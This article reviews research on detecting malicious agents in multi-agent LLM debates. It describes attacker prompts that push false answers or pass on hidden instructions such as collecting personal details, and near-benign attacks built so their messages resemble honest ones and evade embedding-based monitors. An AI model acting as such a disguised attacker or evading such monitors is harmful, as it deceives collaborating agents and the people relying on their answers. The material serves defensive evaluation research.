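The attackers' prompts give their messages a recognisable style. On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, Wang and colleagues told the attacker that its assigned answer was certainly right and that it must guide the other agents towards that answer. On arithmetic, they told it to act as a disruptor and deny the others' answers even when they were correct. In tool attacks, the attacker passed on a hidden instruction unrelated to the group's task. The benign agents were asked only to cooperate on the question. A detector can therefore separate the two groups by picking up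 insistence, contradiction or a change of subject, without information about which answer is true.

XG-Guard's token scores suggest that this is roughly what happens. In the examples that Pan and colleagues show, the words with high scores include "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". An attacker could make the same false claim without the first phrase, whereas an instruction to collect personal data is harder to disguise. (Some punctuation marks also scored highly, which the researchers put down to the embedding model mixing neighbouring words into them.)

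G-Safeguard, the detector that learned from labels, did much worse when the type of attack changed. Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt attacks and tested it on memory attacks, using commonsense questions both times. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, while BlindGuard's was 0.73 to 0.79. In their main tests against the same memory attacks, G-Safeguard had scored 0.94 to 0.96. Its near-perfect figures thus apply to attacks like those in its training data.

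Miao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker. They gave it the correct answer and told it to imitate the reasoning behind that answer while defending the false one. BlindGuard's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.84, close to the 0.75 to 0.86 it scored against the ordinary attack. This is encouraging, but they don't report how similar the imitations were to benign messages, and GPT-4o-mini may have imitated them poorly. The near-benign messages of Zhang and colleagues are a more direct test of whether detectors can catch attacks that resemble benign messages.

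The BlindGuard mistakes that Miao and colleagues examined suggest the opposite. In one example, agents had to estimate how likely it was that a boy called Marcus would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed some malicious agents that stayed on topic and added sensible-sounding reservations, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework too. It flagged benign agents that introduced their own assumption or set out the calculation in an unusual format. The researchers acknowledge that attacks designed to stay close to normal messages may get past the detector.

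None of the three papers tested a language model from 2026. A stronger model could be better than GPT-4o-mini at following an instruction to write inconspicuously, while stronger benign agents might be harder to mislead. The damage also depends on the agents being defended. With the weaker Qwen3-8B in a random graph, 75 per cent of agents ended up wrong or malicious without a defence and 46 per cent with BlindGuard. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 42 and 30 per cent, although Miao and colleagues report a similar AUROC for both models.

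### How often a flag is right

Miao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both put three attackers in each group and had every detector flag exactly three agents, so the detectors were given the number of attackers in advance. In a group of eight, the size that Wang and colleagues used to train for larger groups, three attackers are 37.5 per cent of the members. A real group might have one attacker or, most of the time, none.

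The share of flags that are right, called precision, depends heavily on this number. If a share π of the agents are attackers, and the detector flags a share D of attackers and a share F of benign agents, then

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If a detector catches 80 per cent of attackers and has a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, then with one attacker among eight agents it averages 0.8 correct flags and 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 false ones per round. Only 0.8/2.2 = 36 per cent of its flags are therefore correct.

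| Where the attackers are | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a group of eight | 2.4 | 1.0 | 71% |
| One in a group of eight | 0.8 | 1.4 | 36% |
| One in fifty groups of eight | 0.8 | 79.8 | 1% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. With one attacker among eight agents, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1.3 per cent for 90 per cent of its flags to be correct.

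A rule that always flags three agents is even worse when there are fewer than three attackers. With one attacker, at least two of the three flags are wrong, and with none, all three are. Flagging too few agents is also harmful. When Miao and colleagues limited BlindGuard to flagging two agents instead of three, the share of wrong or malicious agents on general-knowledge questions rose from 20 to 27 per cent in star graphs and from 27 to 34 per cent in random graphs.

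They also tried a version that flags every agent above a fixed score, which an operator could use without knowing the number of attackers. It did about as well against prompt attacks. Against memory attacks, it did worse in two of the four graphs, where around 15 per cent of agents were wrong or malicious instead of 9 per cent. With no defence, the rate in both graphs was more than 20 per cent.

Wrong flags had almost no effect on accuracy in Miao and colleagues' tests without an attacker. On one question set, the groups answered 88 to 92 per cent of the questions correctly with a detector and 90 per cent without. On the other, they answered 98 to 100 per cent correctly. The scores differ in steps of 1.7 points, which suggests about 60 questions per set, and the groups could answer most of them anyway. Silencing an agent does more harm when it is the only one with the right information.

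Pan and colleagues' results for weak detectors are less reassuring. Against memory attacks on commonsense questions, DOMINANT, TAM and a third general-purpose method raised the share of wrong or malicious agents from 21–28 per cent to 38–49 per cent. The detectors may have given the attackers more influence by silencing benign agents, but Pan and colleagues don't examine the cause. When Miao and colleagues tested TAM against the same kind of attack in a chain of agents, the share fell from 27 to 13 per cent, whereas in Pan and colleagues' chain it rose from 21 to 38 per cent. TAM ranked the agents at little better than chance in both papers, so some difference in setup must account for most of the gap, and it is risky to rely on any single attack-success figure from this literature.

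### Rare attacks and new benchmarks

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) examines the same two problems, rarity and unfamiliar data, in detectors for single agents hijacked by hostile text that arrives through a tool. These detectors read a record of the agent's tool calls, not messages between agents. The paper does not audit any of the detectors described above.

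Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 per cent of test cases. None varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. To see what such tests miss, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and set each cut-off to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. One detector, a simple statistical model, had an AUROC of 0.88. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6 per cent, or about twelve false alarms for every attack caught.

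The kind of harmless session mattered as much as the number of attacks. Precision at the same 2 per cent was 11.7 per cent when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when all were "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The equivalent in a debate would be an honest agent that disagrees with everyone, so a group with many dissenters could produce far more false flags than a group that mostly agrees.

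They then moved the detectors to AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of commercial models. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained and tested on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tools and behaviour | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of calls | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
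| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.52 |

The step-embedding detector is the detector most similar to G-Safeguard. An off-the-shelf model embeds each step of the session, and a small network trained on labelled attacks scores the sequence. It was nearly perfect on its own benchmark and no better than chance on the other.

The word-frequency detector helps explain why. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of the benign training sessions and 5 per cent of the attacked ones, an accident of how the text was generated. In AgentDojo, a rule that looked for five fixed attack phrases reached an AUROC of 0.998. A detector could therefore score highly on either benchmark without learning anything general about hijacked agents. The fixed attacker prompts in the G-Safeguard family of tests allow the same shortcut, and the drop from 0.95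 to about 0.6 on a new attack type seems to reflect a milder form of it.

The comparison is limited because AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, language models and definitions of a successful attack. Moving between them is a bigger change than moving from prompt attacks to memory attacks on the same questions. Abbasi and colleagues also built most of the detectors themselves, and their step-embedding detector is a reconstruction of a published design whose code has not been released. BlindGuard and XG-Guard may transfer better than a detector that relies on a fixed model of an attack, because they compare each agent with the others in its own conversation.

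One detector, AlignmentCheck, did carry over from one benchmark to the other. It uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user never set, and it needs no training on either benchmark. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But with Llama and the detector's standard decision rule, fewer than one in ten alarms would be real at a 2 per cent attack rate.

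## Why a detector can accept a false message: the geometric argument

A detector's developers can't show it every harmless message in advance, so it also has to accept messages that resemble the harmless examples it was trained on. A false message that resembles those examples closely enough will pass too. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about distances between embeddings. They also argue that training on conspicuous attackers makes a detector accept more than it needs to. The theorem is correct but narrow, and the claim about training goes beyond what they prove.

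### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a detector gives every embedding h a score s(h) and accepts the message if the score is zero or more. High scores mean benign here. (For G-Safeguard with a cut-off of 0.5, s is the learned function f with its sign reversed.)

The theorem assumes that the score changes gradually. Between any two embeddings u and v, it differs by at most L times the straight-line distance between them:

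|s(u) − s(v)| ≤ L |u − v|

Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz. L limits how steep the score can be.

The theorem also assumes that every possible embedding of a benign message, including those outside the training data, scores at least γ (gamma), a number above zero.

It follows that the detector accepts every embedding within a distance of γ/L of a benign one. Take an attacker's embedding h whose nearest benign embedding, b, is at distance d. The score at b is at least γ, and between b and h it can fall by at most L × d, so

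s(h) ≥ γ − L d

The right-hand side is zero or more whenever d is at most γ/L, which completes the proof.

With γ = 1.2 and L = 2, the radius is 0.6. For embeddings of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so a radius of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

| Cosine distance to the nearest benign embedding | Straight-line distance | Lowest possible score |
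|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

In the planets example, agent 4's message about Saturn had a cosine distance of 0.20 from agent 2's. That is just outside the radius, so this detector might or might not accept it. If agent 4 reworded the message and reduced the distance to 0.08, the detector would have to accept it, whatever the message claimed about Saturn.

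The radius is a minimum because L is the score's steepest slope anywhere. If the score falls more slowly near the benign messages, the detector also accepts embeddings farther out.

Zhang and colleagues define the separation rate, Sep(c), as the share of attack embeddings that lie at least a distance c from every benign embedding. If an attacker sent four messages whose embeddings were 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 from the nearest benign embedding, Sep(0.6) would be 0.5. The detector in the example would be certain to accept the messages at 0.2 and 0.4. A high separation rate means the attacks are easy to tell from benign messages, which Zhang and colleagues argue was true of the attacks in earlier tests.

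### Whether conspicuous attacks widen the region

The theorem takes γ and L as given, while the claim about training concerns how a detector ends up with a wide region. If the attackers in the training data are far from the benign agents, the detector can separate the two without drawing its boundary close to the benign messages. Zhang and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy, the penalty G-Safeguard also uses, can then produce a large γ. They don't prove this step but cite two papers about classifiers in general.

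In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) study a linear score, a weighted sum of an input's entries, on data that some weighted sum can classify without error. Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the penalty. They prove that the scores of correctly classified examples then grow without limit, but so does the length of the weight vector, which is L for a linear score.

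The radius depends only on the ratio γ/L, so a large γ alone does not widen the region. Doubling every weight turns γ = 1.2 and L = 2 into 2.4 and 4, but the radius is still 0.6 and the detector makes the same decisions. Soudry and colleagues prove that this ratio approaches the largest value any linear boundary could achieve on the training data. The boundary ends up roughly halfway between the nearest benign and malicious examples, so the radius is about 0.6 if they are 1.2 apart and about 0.1 if they are 0.2 apart.

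For linear detectors, the cited result supports the claim that distant training attacks leave a wide region. However, training approaches the limit very slowly, and Soudry and colleagues warn that other training methods, such as the popular Adam, lead to a different boundary. G-Safeguard's score is also not linear in the embeddings, because they pass through a graph neural network first.

A wide margin is normally an advantage. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of such results, uses it to explain why classifiers do well on new data. That explanation depends on the new data being of the same kind as the training data, and an attacker can write something different.

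In the other cited paper, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested how well detectors recognise images and DNA sequences from unfamiliar classes. They report that outliers resembling the familiar classes are the hardest to detect, which fits the general concern, but they don't claim that cross-entropy training enlarges a margin.

The widening claim also doesn't directly apply to detectors that learn without labelled attacks. *GUARDIAN* (2025) has no training attacks to keep its boundary at a distance. BlindGuard learns from artificial attackers at a cosine distance of about 0.22 from benign messages, with no suspicious examples any closer, which could leave a similar gap for a different reason.

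### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not require h to be a text embedding, so it also applies to token confidence, a score of how sure a model was of its words. If a detector accepts messages with a confidence of at least 0.5, and every benign message scores at least 0.7, it will also accept a false message that scores 0.6. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer confidence to embeddings. To justify using another signal, one would have to show that attackers find it harder to imitate.

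The theorem also doesn't show that a persuasive falsehood can fit inside the region. An attacker needs a real text that is false, convincing and close to a benign message, and these requirements may conflict. It is hard to argue for Saturn in a message that closely follows an argument for Jupiter. But replacing one planet's name with the other may hardly move an embedding that mostly reflects topic and style. Only experiments can settle this, and Zhang and colleagues did find messages that misled groups despite being close to benign ones.

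Zhang and colleagues report neither γ nor L for any real detector, so the size of the guaranteed region is unknown. Neural networks can be very steep, which would make the region small. With γ = 1.2 and L = 200, for example, the radius would be 0.006, a cosine distance of 0.000018, and the theorem would cover little more than near-copies of benign messages. Zhang and colleagues measured average cosine distances between messages, but applying the theorem requires the distance to the nearest benign embedding and a radius to compare it with.

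The second premise is also strict. If every benign embedding scores above zero, the detector never raises a false alarm, which is not true of any detector described so far. A weaker version of the theorem still holds without this premise, because the detector accepts everything within k/L of any benign embedding with a positive score k. An attacker then has to imitate a message that scores well above zero, since imitating a borderline one leaves less room for changes.

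The phrase "every benign embedding" is also a problem. A language model typically gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a benign agent could in principle write the attacker's exact message, and honest mistakes make this a practical concern. If the phrase is taken literally, the benign set includes nearly everything, and the separation rate is close to zero for any attack. The definitions are useful only if the benign set means the region where most benign messages fall. The overlap limit below handles this problem better because it works with probabilities.

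### Tightening the boundary

A developer can respond to the theorem by moving the boundary closer to the benign messages. Suppose all embeddings lay on a line, with the benign ones between 0 and 1 and the false ones starting at 1.2. A boundary at 1.6 would miss many false messages, but one at 1.1 would catch them all without a false alarm. One way to move the boundary is to add correctly labeled false messages that lie close to the benign ones to the training data.

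Fort and colleagues' results suggest that a few examples can be enough. They trained an image model on 100 classes and tested whether a detector could recognise pictures from ten other, similar classes. Without outlier examples, its AUROC was 96 per cent. This rose to 98.7 per cent with one labelled picture from each outlier class and 99.5 per cent with ten. On DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, up to 100 examples per class raised AUROC from 77 to 88 per cent.

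These conditions are favourable because the test outliers came from the same classes as the examples. An attacker can switch to a style that the developer has never labelled, and G-Safeguard did badly in that situation.

A tighter boundary is also more likely to exclude benign messages that differ from those in the training data. In Fort and colleagues' image tests, for example, a detector with an AUROC of 96 per cent wrongly flagged 19 per cent of the familiar images when its cut-off was set to catch 95 per cent of outliers. At the same detection rate, a detector with an AUROC of 92 per cent wrongly flagged 38 per cent.

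### When the embeddings overlap

Tightening works if benign and malicious embeddings are close but separate. If they overlap, every boundary makes mistakes, and the amount of overlap limits how good any detector can be. Suppose embeddings fall into three regions:

| Region | Share of benign messages | Share of malicious messages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

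The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. Here it is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For continuous embeddings with densities p and q, the sum becomes an integral:

TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The share of targets a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most this distance, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains for detectors of machine-written essays. A rule that selects region C flags 50 per cent of malicious messages and 10 per cent of benign ones, a difference of 40 points, so no other rule based on these regions has a larger one.

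Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious messages caught and the share of benign messages accepted, which here is (50 + 90)/2 = 70 per cent. Its highest possible value is

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) derives this formula in a study of models that rank stocks, but it holds for any two distributions. The paper also applies the data-processing inequality, a general result that no later processing of the same data can increase the total variation distance.

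Processing can easily reduce this distance. If a detector treated regions A and C as one, the combined region would hold 70 per cent of each kind of message and the difference would disappear. But no way of merging, renaming or transforming the regions can raise the distance above 0.4. If an embedding model gives a message about Jupiter and one about Saturn the same embedding, no neural network can use that embedding to tell them apart.

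This limit applies to a particular embedding, and the original text may contain information that the embedding loses. In Fort and colleagues' image tests, the same scoring method reached an AUROC of 82 per cent with embeddings from one network and 96 per cent with embeddings from another. A different text encoder could likewise preserve a difference that the first one lost.

Some classes overlap even before anything is embedded. Fort and colleagues found many vans among their "automobile" outliers, but the familiar class "bus" also contains vans, so no model could separate the two classes completely. Honest mistakes and deliberate lies can overlap in the same way.

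### Two bell curves

Zhang and colleagues report that the embedding signal scores 0.94 in the first round against conspicuous attackers and 0.62 on average against near-benign ones. These scores appear to be AUROC, though they don't name the measure beside the figures.

To picture the difference, suppose that the suspicion scores of benign messages form a bell curve, and that those of malicious messages form another of the same width, shifted by d standard deviations. Then

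AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference varies more than either score alone. The corresponding total variation distance is 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

| | AUROC 0.94 | AUROC 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the centres, in standard deviations | 2.2 | 0.43 |
| Total variation distance | 0.73 | 0.17 |
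| Best balanced accuracy | 86% | 59% |
| Benign messages flagged when the detector catches 80% of malicious ones | 9% | 66% |

With a gap of 0.43, the curves almost coincide. The balanced accuracy is 59 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent of a coin toss. An operator who wanted to catch most of the attackers would also have to silence most of the benign agents.

These overlaps are between the detector's scores. The embeddings may overlap less, because a detector can waste information that they contain. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives an upper limit on AUROC and constructs a case that reaches it:

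AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

By this formula, an AUROC of 0.62 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.13 between the embeddings, but the true distance could be far larger. A low score for one detector therefore doesn't prove that the embeddings are inseparable. A detector trained on near-benign messages might do much better with the same embeddings.

### What neighbours and earlier messages add

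The data-processing limit applies to a fixed set of inputs, so a detector can get past it by using more inputs, most obviously the other agents' messages. An argument for Saturn looks ordinary in a group where most agents favour Saturn, but it stands out when the others all cite Jupiter's ten-hour day. *SAIGuard* (2026) includes a comparison method based on the assumption that abnormal agents have embeddings unlike those of their neighbours.

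G-Safeguard (Wang et al.) also combines each agent's vector with those of its neighbours. The theorem still holds if all distances are measured between these combined vectors. But two similar messages can have very different combined vectors if they come from different conversations, so a message similar to a benign one isn't certain to pass the detector.

Comparing neighbours can still flag honest dissenters, and an attacker stops standing out once other agents adopt its claim. After agent 2 repeats the spacecraft story, agent 4 is no longer the only agent arguing for Saturn.

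An agent's earlier messages can also help. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that the usual limits assume a single known distribution of human writing, although writers differ. Messages also differ between agents with different roles or underlying models, and those from a benign agent with an unusual role might always fall in region C. A record of its past messages would show that this is normal for that agent, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had controlled the agent from the start.

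Several messages also provide more evidence than one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the total variation distance between two sources approaches 1 as a detector collects more independent samples from each. In the bell-curve example, averaging the scores of n independent messages multiplies the gap by √n. Three messages would raise AUROC from 0.62 to 0.70, and about 26 would raise it to 0.94. The real gain would probably be smaller, because most debates end after a few rounds and an agent tends to repeat its own arguments, which makes its messages far from independent.

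## Tests in which false messages read like benign ones

The theorem about acceptance regions does not settle whether a message can be false, persuasive and close to benign messages at once. Zhang and colleagues tested two published detectors, G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN, on such messages and found that the detectors often did little against them. Some groups of agents did worse with a detector than without one. But the results depend heavily on the task and the language model, and G-Safeguard still helped on mathematics problems.

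### Three models, three question sets

The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B or GPT-4o-mini, all fairly small models. Their tasks were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (a test set called MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and puzzles that take several steps of reasoning (BBH). The communication graphs were chains, stars and random graphs with few links.

Zhang and colleagues compared a conspicuous attack, like those in earlier tests, with three near-benign attacks. In the near-benign attacks, the attackers' messages either stayed close to the benign messages or made the benign messages spread further apart.

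The paper doesn't state how many agents, attackers or questions it used. Its accuracy figures differ by multiples of 0.2 points on MMLU and GSM8K and 0.5 points on BBH, which suggests about 500 questions each for MMLU and GSM8K and 200 for BBH. With 500 questions, chance alone can shift an accuracy of 40 per cent by 4 points either way.

### An honest dissenter can look as unusual as an attacker

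The table gives average cosine distances between pairs of messages, measured on MMLU with Llama agents.

| Attack | Attacker and benign agent | Two benign agents that agree | Two benign agents that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 0.236 | 0.114 | 0.198 |
| Near-benign, close | 0.176 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| Near-benign, closest | 0.156 | 0.106 | 0.162 |
| Near-benign, scattering | 0.205 | 0.109 | 0.239 |

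Benign agents that agree write similar messages, at a distance of about 0.11. An attacker's messages are clearly farther away, but so are those of a benign agent that disagrees. In the last two rows, the messages of two disagreeing benign agents are farther from each other than the attacker's messages are from theirs.

Suppose five agents discuss which planet has the shortest day. Three answer Jupiter, one makes an honest mistake and answers Neptune, and a malicious one answers Saturn. If each pair of messages has the average distance from the "closest" row, the average distance from the other four is 0.133 for each agent that answers Jupiter, 0.156 for the attacker and 0.161 for the honest dissenter. A rule that flags the most distant message would therefore flag the honest dissenter. With the distances for the conspicuous attack, the attacker scores 0.236 and the dissenter 0.208, so the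 rule narrowly picks the attacker.

Real detectors use more than average distances, and averages don't show how much individual messages vary. The figures for disagreeing benign agents also probably include some pairs in which one agent has the right answer and the other has adopted the attacker's, because a misled agent still counts as benign. Zhang and colleagues don't separately report the distance for agents that disagree without having been misled.

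Dissenters are right often enough for this confusion to matter. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three agents from different suppliers debated 1,754 questions with no attacker. Their final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right in 175 of those splits (25.5 per cent). Majority voting answered 74.3 per cent of all questions correctly. Siding with the dissenter in exactly those 175 cases would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

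Silencing a lone dissenter just before a majority vote doesn't change the result, because the dissenter would be outvoted anyway. The harm comes from silencing it earlier, when it might still persuade the other agents. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of debates on logical reasoning, suggests that good debates depend more on agents' willingness to revise a wrong consensus in light of a minority's reasoning than on keeping a majority together.

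It is hard to tell a useful dissenter from a harmful one, even with a record of the whole debate. In the tests by He and colleagues, a language model that decided when to overrule the majority lowered overall accuracy. A small statistical classifier did better, and 81 per cent of its changes to the group's answer were improvements. Its inputs include whether the dissenter kept its position and offered new arguments. A malicious agent can do both, so the classifier might favour its answer.

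### Group accuracy with and without a detector

The next table gives the percentage of questions that the groups answered correctly. The last three columns are averages over the three near-benign attacks.

| Language model and questions | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, G-Safeguard | Attack, GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 65.0 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 46.2 |
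| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 67.0 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 79.0 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, BBH | 88.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 76.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 93.2 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, BBH | 73.0 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 57.7 |

With Llama on MMLU, the attacks cut accuracy from 65.0 to 38.8 per cent. G-Safeguard made almost no difference, and GUARDIAN lowered accuracy by another 6 points. On BBH, G-Safeguard lowered the accuracy of Llama groups by 15 points beyond the loss from the attack, and GUARDIAN lowered it by 18.

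A detector does clear harm only if it silences benign agents, because one that only missed attackers would leave the group about where it was without a defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detectors may prune benign messages as well as miss the attacker. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, three benign agents, each with a stubbornness of 0.2 and equal trust in all its neighbours, settle at 0.57, where 1 is the attacker's position. If a detector silences one of them, the other two divide their trust among fewer neighbours and settle at 0.67.

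Results were much better for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where embedding-based detectors recovered most of the accuracy lost to near-benign messages. The attacks lowered accuracy from 91.2 to 80.6 per cent; G-Safeguard raised it to 89.3 per cent and GUARDIAN to 87.1 per cent.

G-Safeguard helped where the groups did well without an attacker. In the four rows with an attack-free accuracy above 87 per cent, it raised accuracy under attack by 2.8 to 8.7 points. In the other five, the change ranged from −15 to +0.5 points. One possible reason is that agents which are nearly always right also nearly always agree, so a false answer stands out more than it would among frequent honest mistakes. But three of the four favourable rows are for mathematics problems, so the cause could also lie in how agents write out calculations.

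GUARDIAN raised accuracy in only two of the nine rows, both with Qwen3-4B, and one of those gains was just 0.3 points.

The small differences in the table mean little. In groups without an attacker, switching on a detector changed accuracy by between −6 and +5.5 points. These groups had no attackers to remove, so the changes reflect chance or the effects of silencing benign agents. A gain or loss of 2 or 3 points under attack could have the same causes.

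### Disguise makes an attack weaker

The averages hide large differences between attacks. These are the accuracies for Llama on MMLU:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 |
| Near-benign, close | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 |
| Near-benign, closest | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| Near-benign, scattering | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 |

Without a defence, the conspicuous attack did by far the most harm. G-Safeguard recovered 21 of the 43.6 points lost to it, or 48 per cent. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim that their detector recovers over 40 per cent of performance under prompt attacks. G-Safeguard recovered only 2 per cent of the loss, on average, under the near-benign attacks.

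An attacker who knows which defence is in place will choose the attack that works best against it. The conspicuous attack works best against an undefended group, leaving accuracy at 21.4 per cent. The attack whose messages lie closest to benign ones works best against either detector, leaving accuracy at 30.2 per cent. Both detectors therefore raise accuracy under the worst of these four attacks by about 9 points, even though they make the near-benign attack more harmful. A better near-benign attack could erase this gain.

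Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, describe a similar trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection, using a detector without embeddings. It builds a personality profile of each agent from its messages and questions the agent further. In groups led by a coordinator, its F1 score, which combines precision and the share of attackers caught on a scale from 0 to 100, was above 89 for open attackers and 67 to 78 for disguised ones. The more openly disruptive strategies also tended to do more damage. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the attacks themselves and not only from a weakness of embeddings.

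### How the signal fades as benign agents repeat the claim

Several messages should give a detector more evidence than one, as long as the later messages are as informative as the first. In Zhang and colleagues' tests they were not. Against near-benign attacks, the embedding signal's AUROC was 0.60 in round 1, 0.52 in round 2 and 0.50, pure chance, in round 3. Against the conspicuous attack, it only slipped from 0.94 to 0.90. (The figure of 0.62 mentioned earlier comes from runs that also withheld messages with low token confidence. There the signal faded more slowly, to 0.55.)

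Most of the loss in AUROC was already present in round 1, when agents answer without having read each other's messages. The AUROC in that round was 0.34 lower than for the conspicuous attack, and the gap grew by another 0.10 over the next two rounds.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to benign agents repeating what the attacker wrote, which draws all the embeddings towards one cluster. In a simplified example with one attacker and four benign agents, two messages are 0.10 apart if they support the same answer and 0.18 apart if they don't. These are rounded figures close to the measured ones. Each agent's suspicion score is its average distance from the other four.

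| Benign agents that repeat the false claim | Attacker's score | Score of a benign agent that is still right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Two | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Three | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Once two benign agents have adopted the false claim, the agents that still have the correct answer look more suspicious than the attacker. After a third adopts it, a detector that flags the most distant agent would flag the only one still correct. The misled agents get the same score as the attacker, so even a detector that knew which answer was false could not tell from these distances which agent introduced it.

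Other groups may repeat false claims much less. In *MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for debates, three compromised agents out of five gave the same wrong answer, and the attack succeeded in 28.3 per cent of cases. Yet at most 3.26 per cent of the honest agents whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one. The attackers won mainly through their own votes. In such a group, few benign messages would become more like the attackers' messages, so an embedding signal should last longer. *MADBench* notes that better-crafted proposals and evidence might persuade more agents.

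When agents adopt the majority's wording, their messages can also agree more than their internal states do. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that when agents gave in to a majority, their activations still represented the premise behind their original answer, though this doesn't prove that they still believed it. Text embeddings are computed from the messages alone, so they don't measure this difference.

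### Dense graphs shorten the time to act

Zhang and colleagues tested graphs of different density. For each, they recorded the first round in which AUROC dropped below a threshold and the share of questions on which the group ended with the attacker's target answer. In the random graphs, each possible one-way link exists with the probability shown.

| Graph | First round below the threshold | Attack success at the end |
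|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.1 | 3 | 16% |
| Chain | 3 | 18% |
| Random, 0.3 | 2 | 21% |
| Star | 2 | 22% |
| Random, 0.5 | 2 | 28% |
| Random, 0.7 | 1 | 37% |
| Random, 0.9 | 1 | 41% |
| Complete | 1 | 48% |

In graphs with more links, the signal faded sooner and the attack succeeded more often. A defence that waits a round or two in a dense graph therefore has little signal left to detect.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the threshold or say whether the AUROC is for the embedding signal or for token confidence, though they write that both fade faster in dense graphs. The signal is also already weak in round 1, which is odd if agents wrote those messages before reading any others, because the graph couldn't have affected them yet. Zhang and colleagues may have numbered the rounds from 0 here, as they do in their examples. Or the detector's score may have depended directly on the graph, since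 G-Safeguard mixes each agent's embedding with those of its neighbours.

Sparse graphs also protect agents by isolating them, which defeats the purpose of a group. In a group of eight with a link probability of 0.1, an agent has a 0.9⁷ = 48 per cent chance of receiving no messages. Such an agent can't adopt a false claim from another agent, but the others can't correct its mistakes either.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the complete graph held up better than the star against a single attacker on factual questions, but it did badly against five attackers on arithmetic. Several attackers per group might therefore explain Zhang and colleagues' result, but they don't report how many they used.

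### Other tests of the same detectors

Direct replication has not established how general these failures are. *PropGuard* (2026) uses G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN as baselines for a new defence, and *SAIGuard* uses G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, but neither repeats the near-benign test.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, and its results are partly different. It introduces AcMAS, a detector based on activations, and compares it with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard on groups of gpt-oss-20b agents. Although the attackers' injected text copied the format and style of benign text, G-Safeguard reached an AUROC of 0.94 on commonsense questions and BlindGuard reached 0.82. The attack succeeded in 91 per cent of cases without a defence, 19 per cent with G-Safeguard and 25 per cent with BlindGuard.

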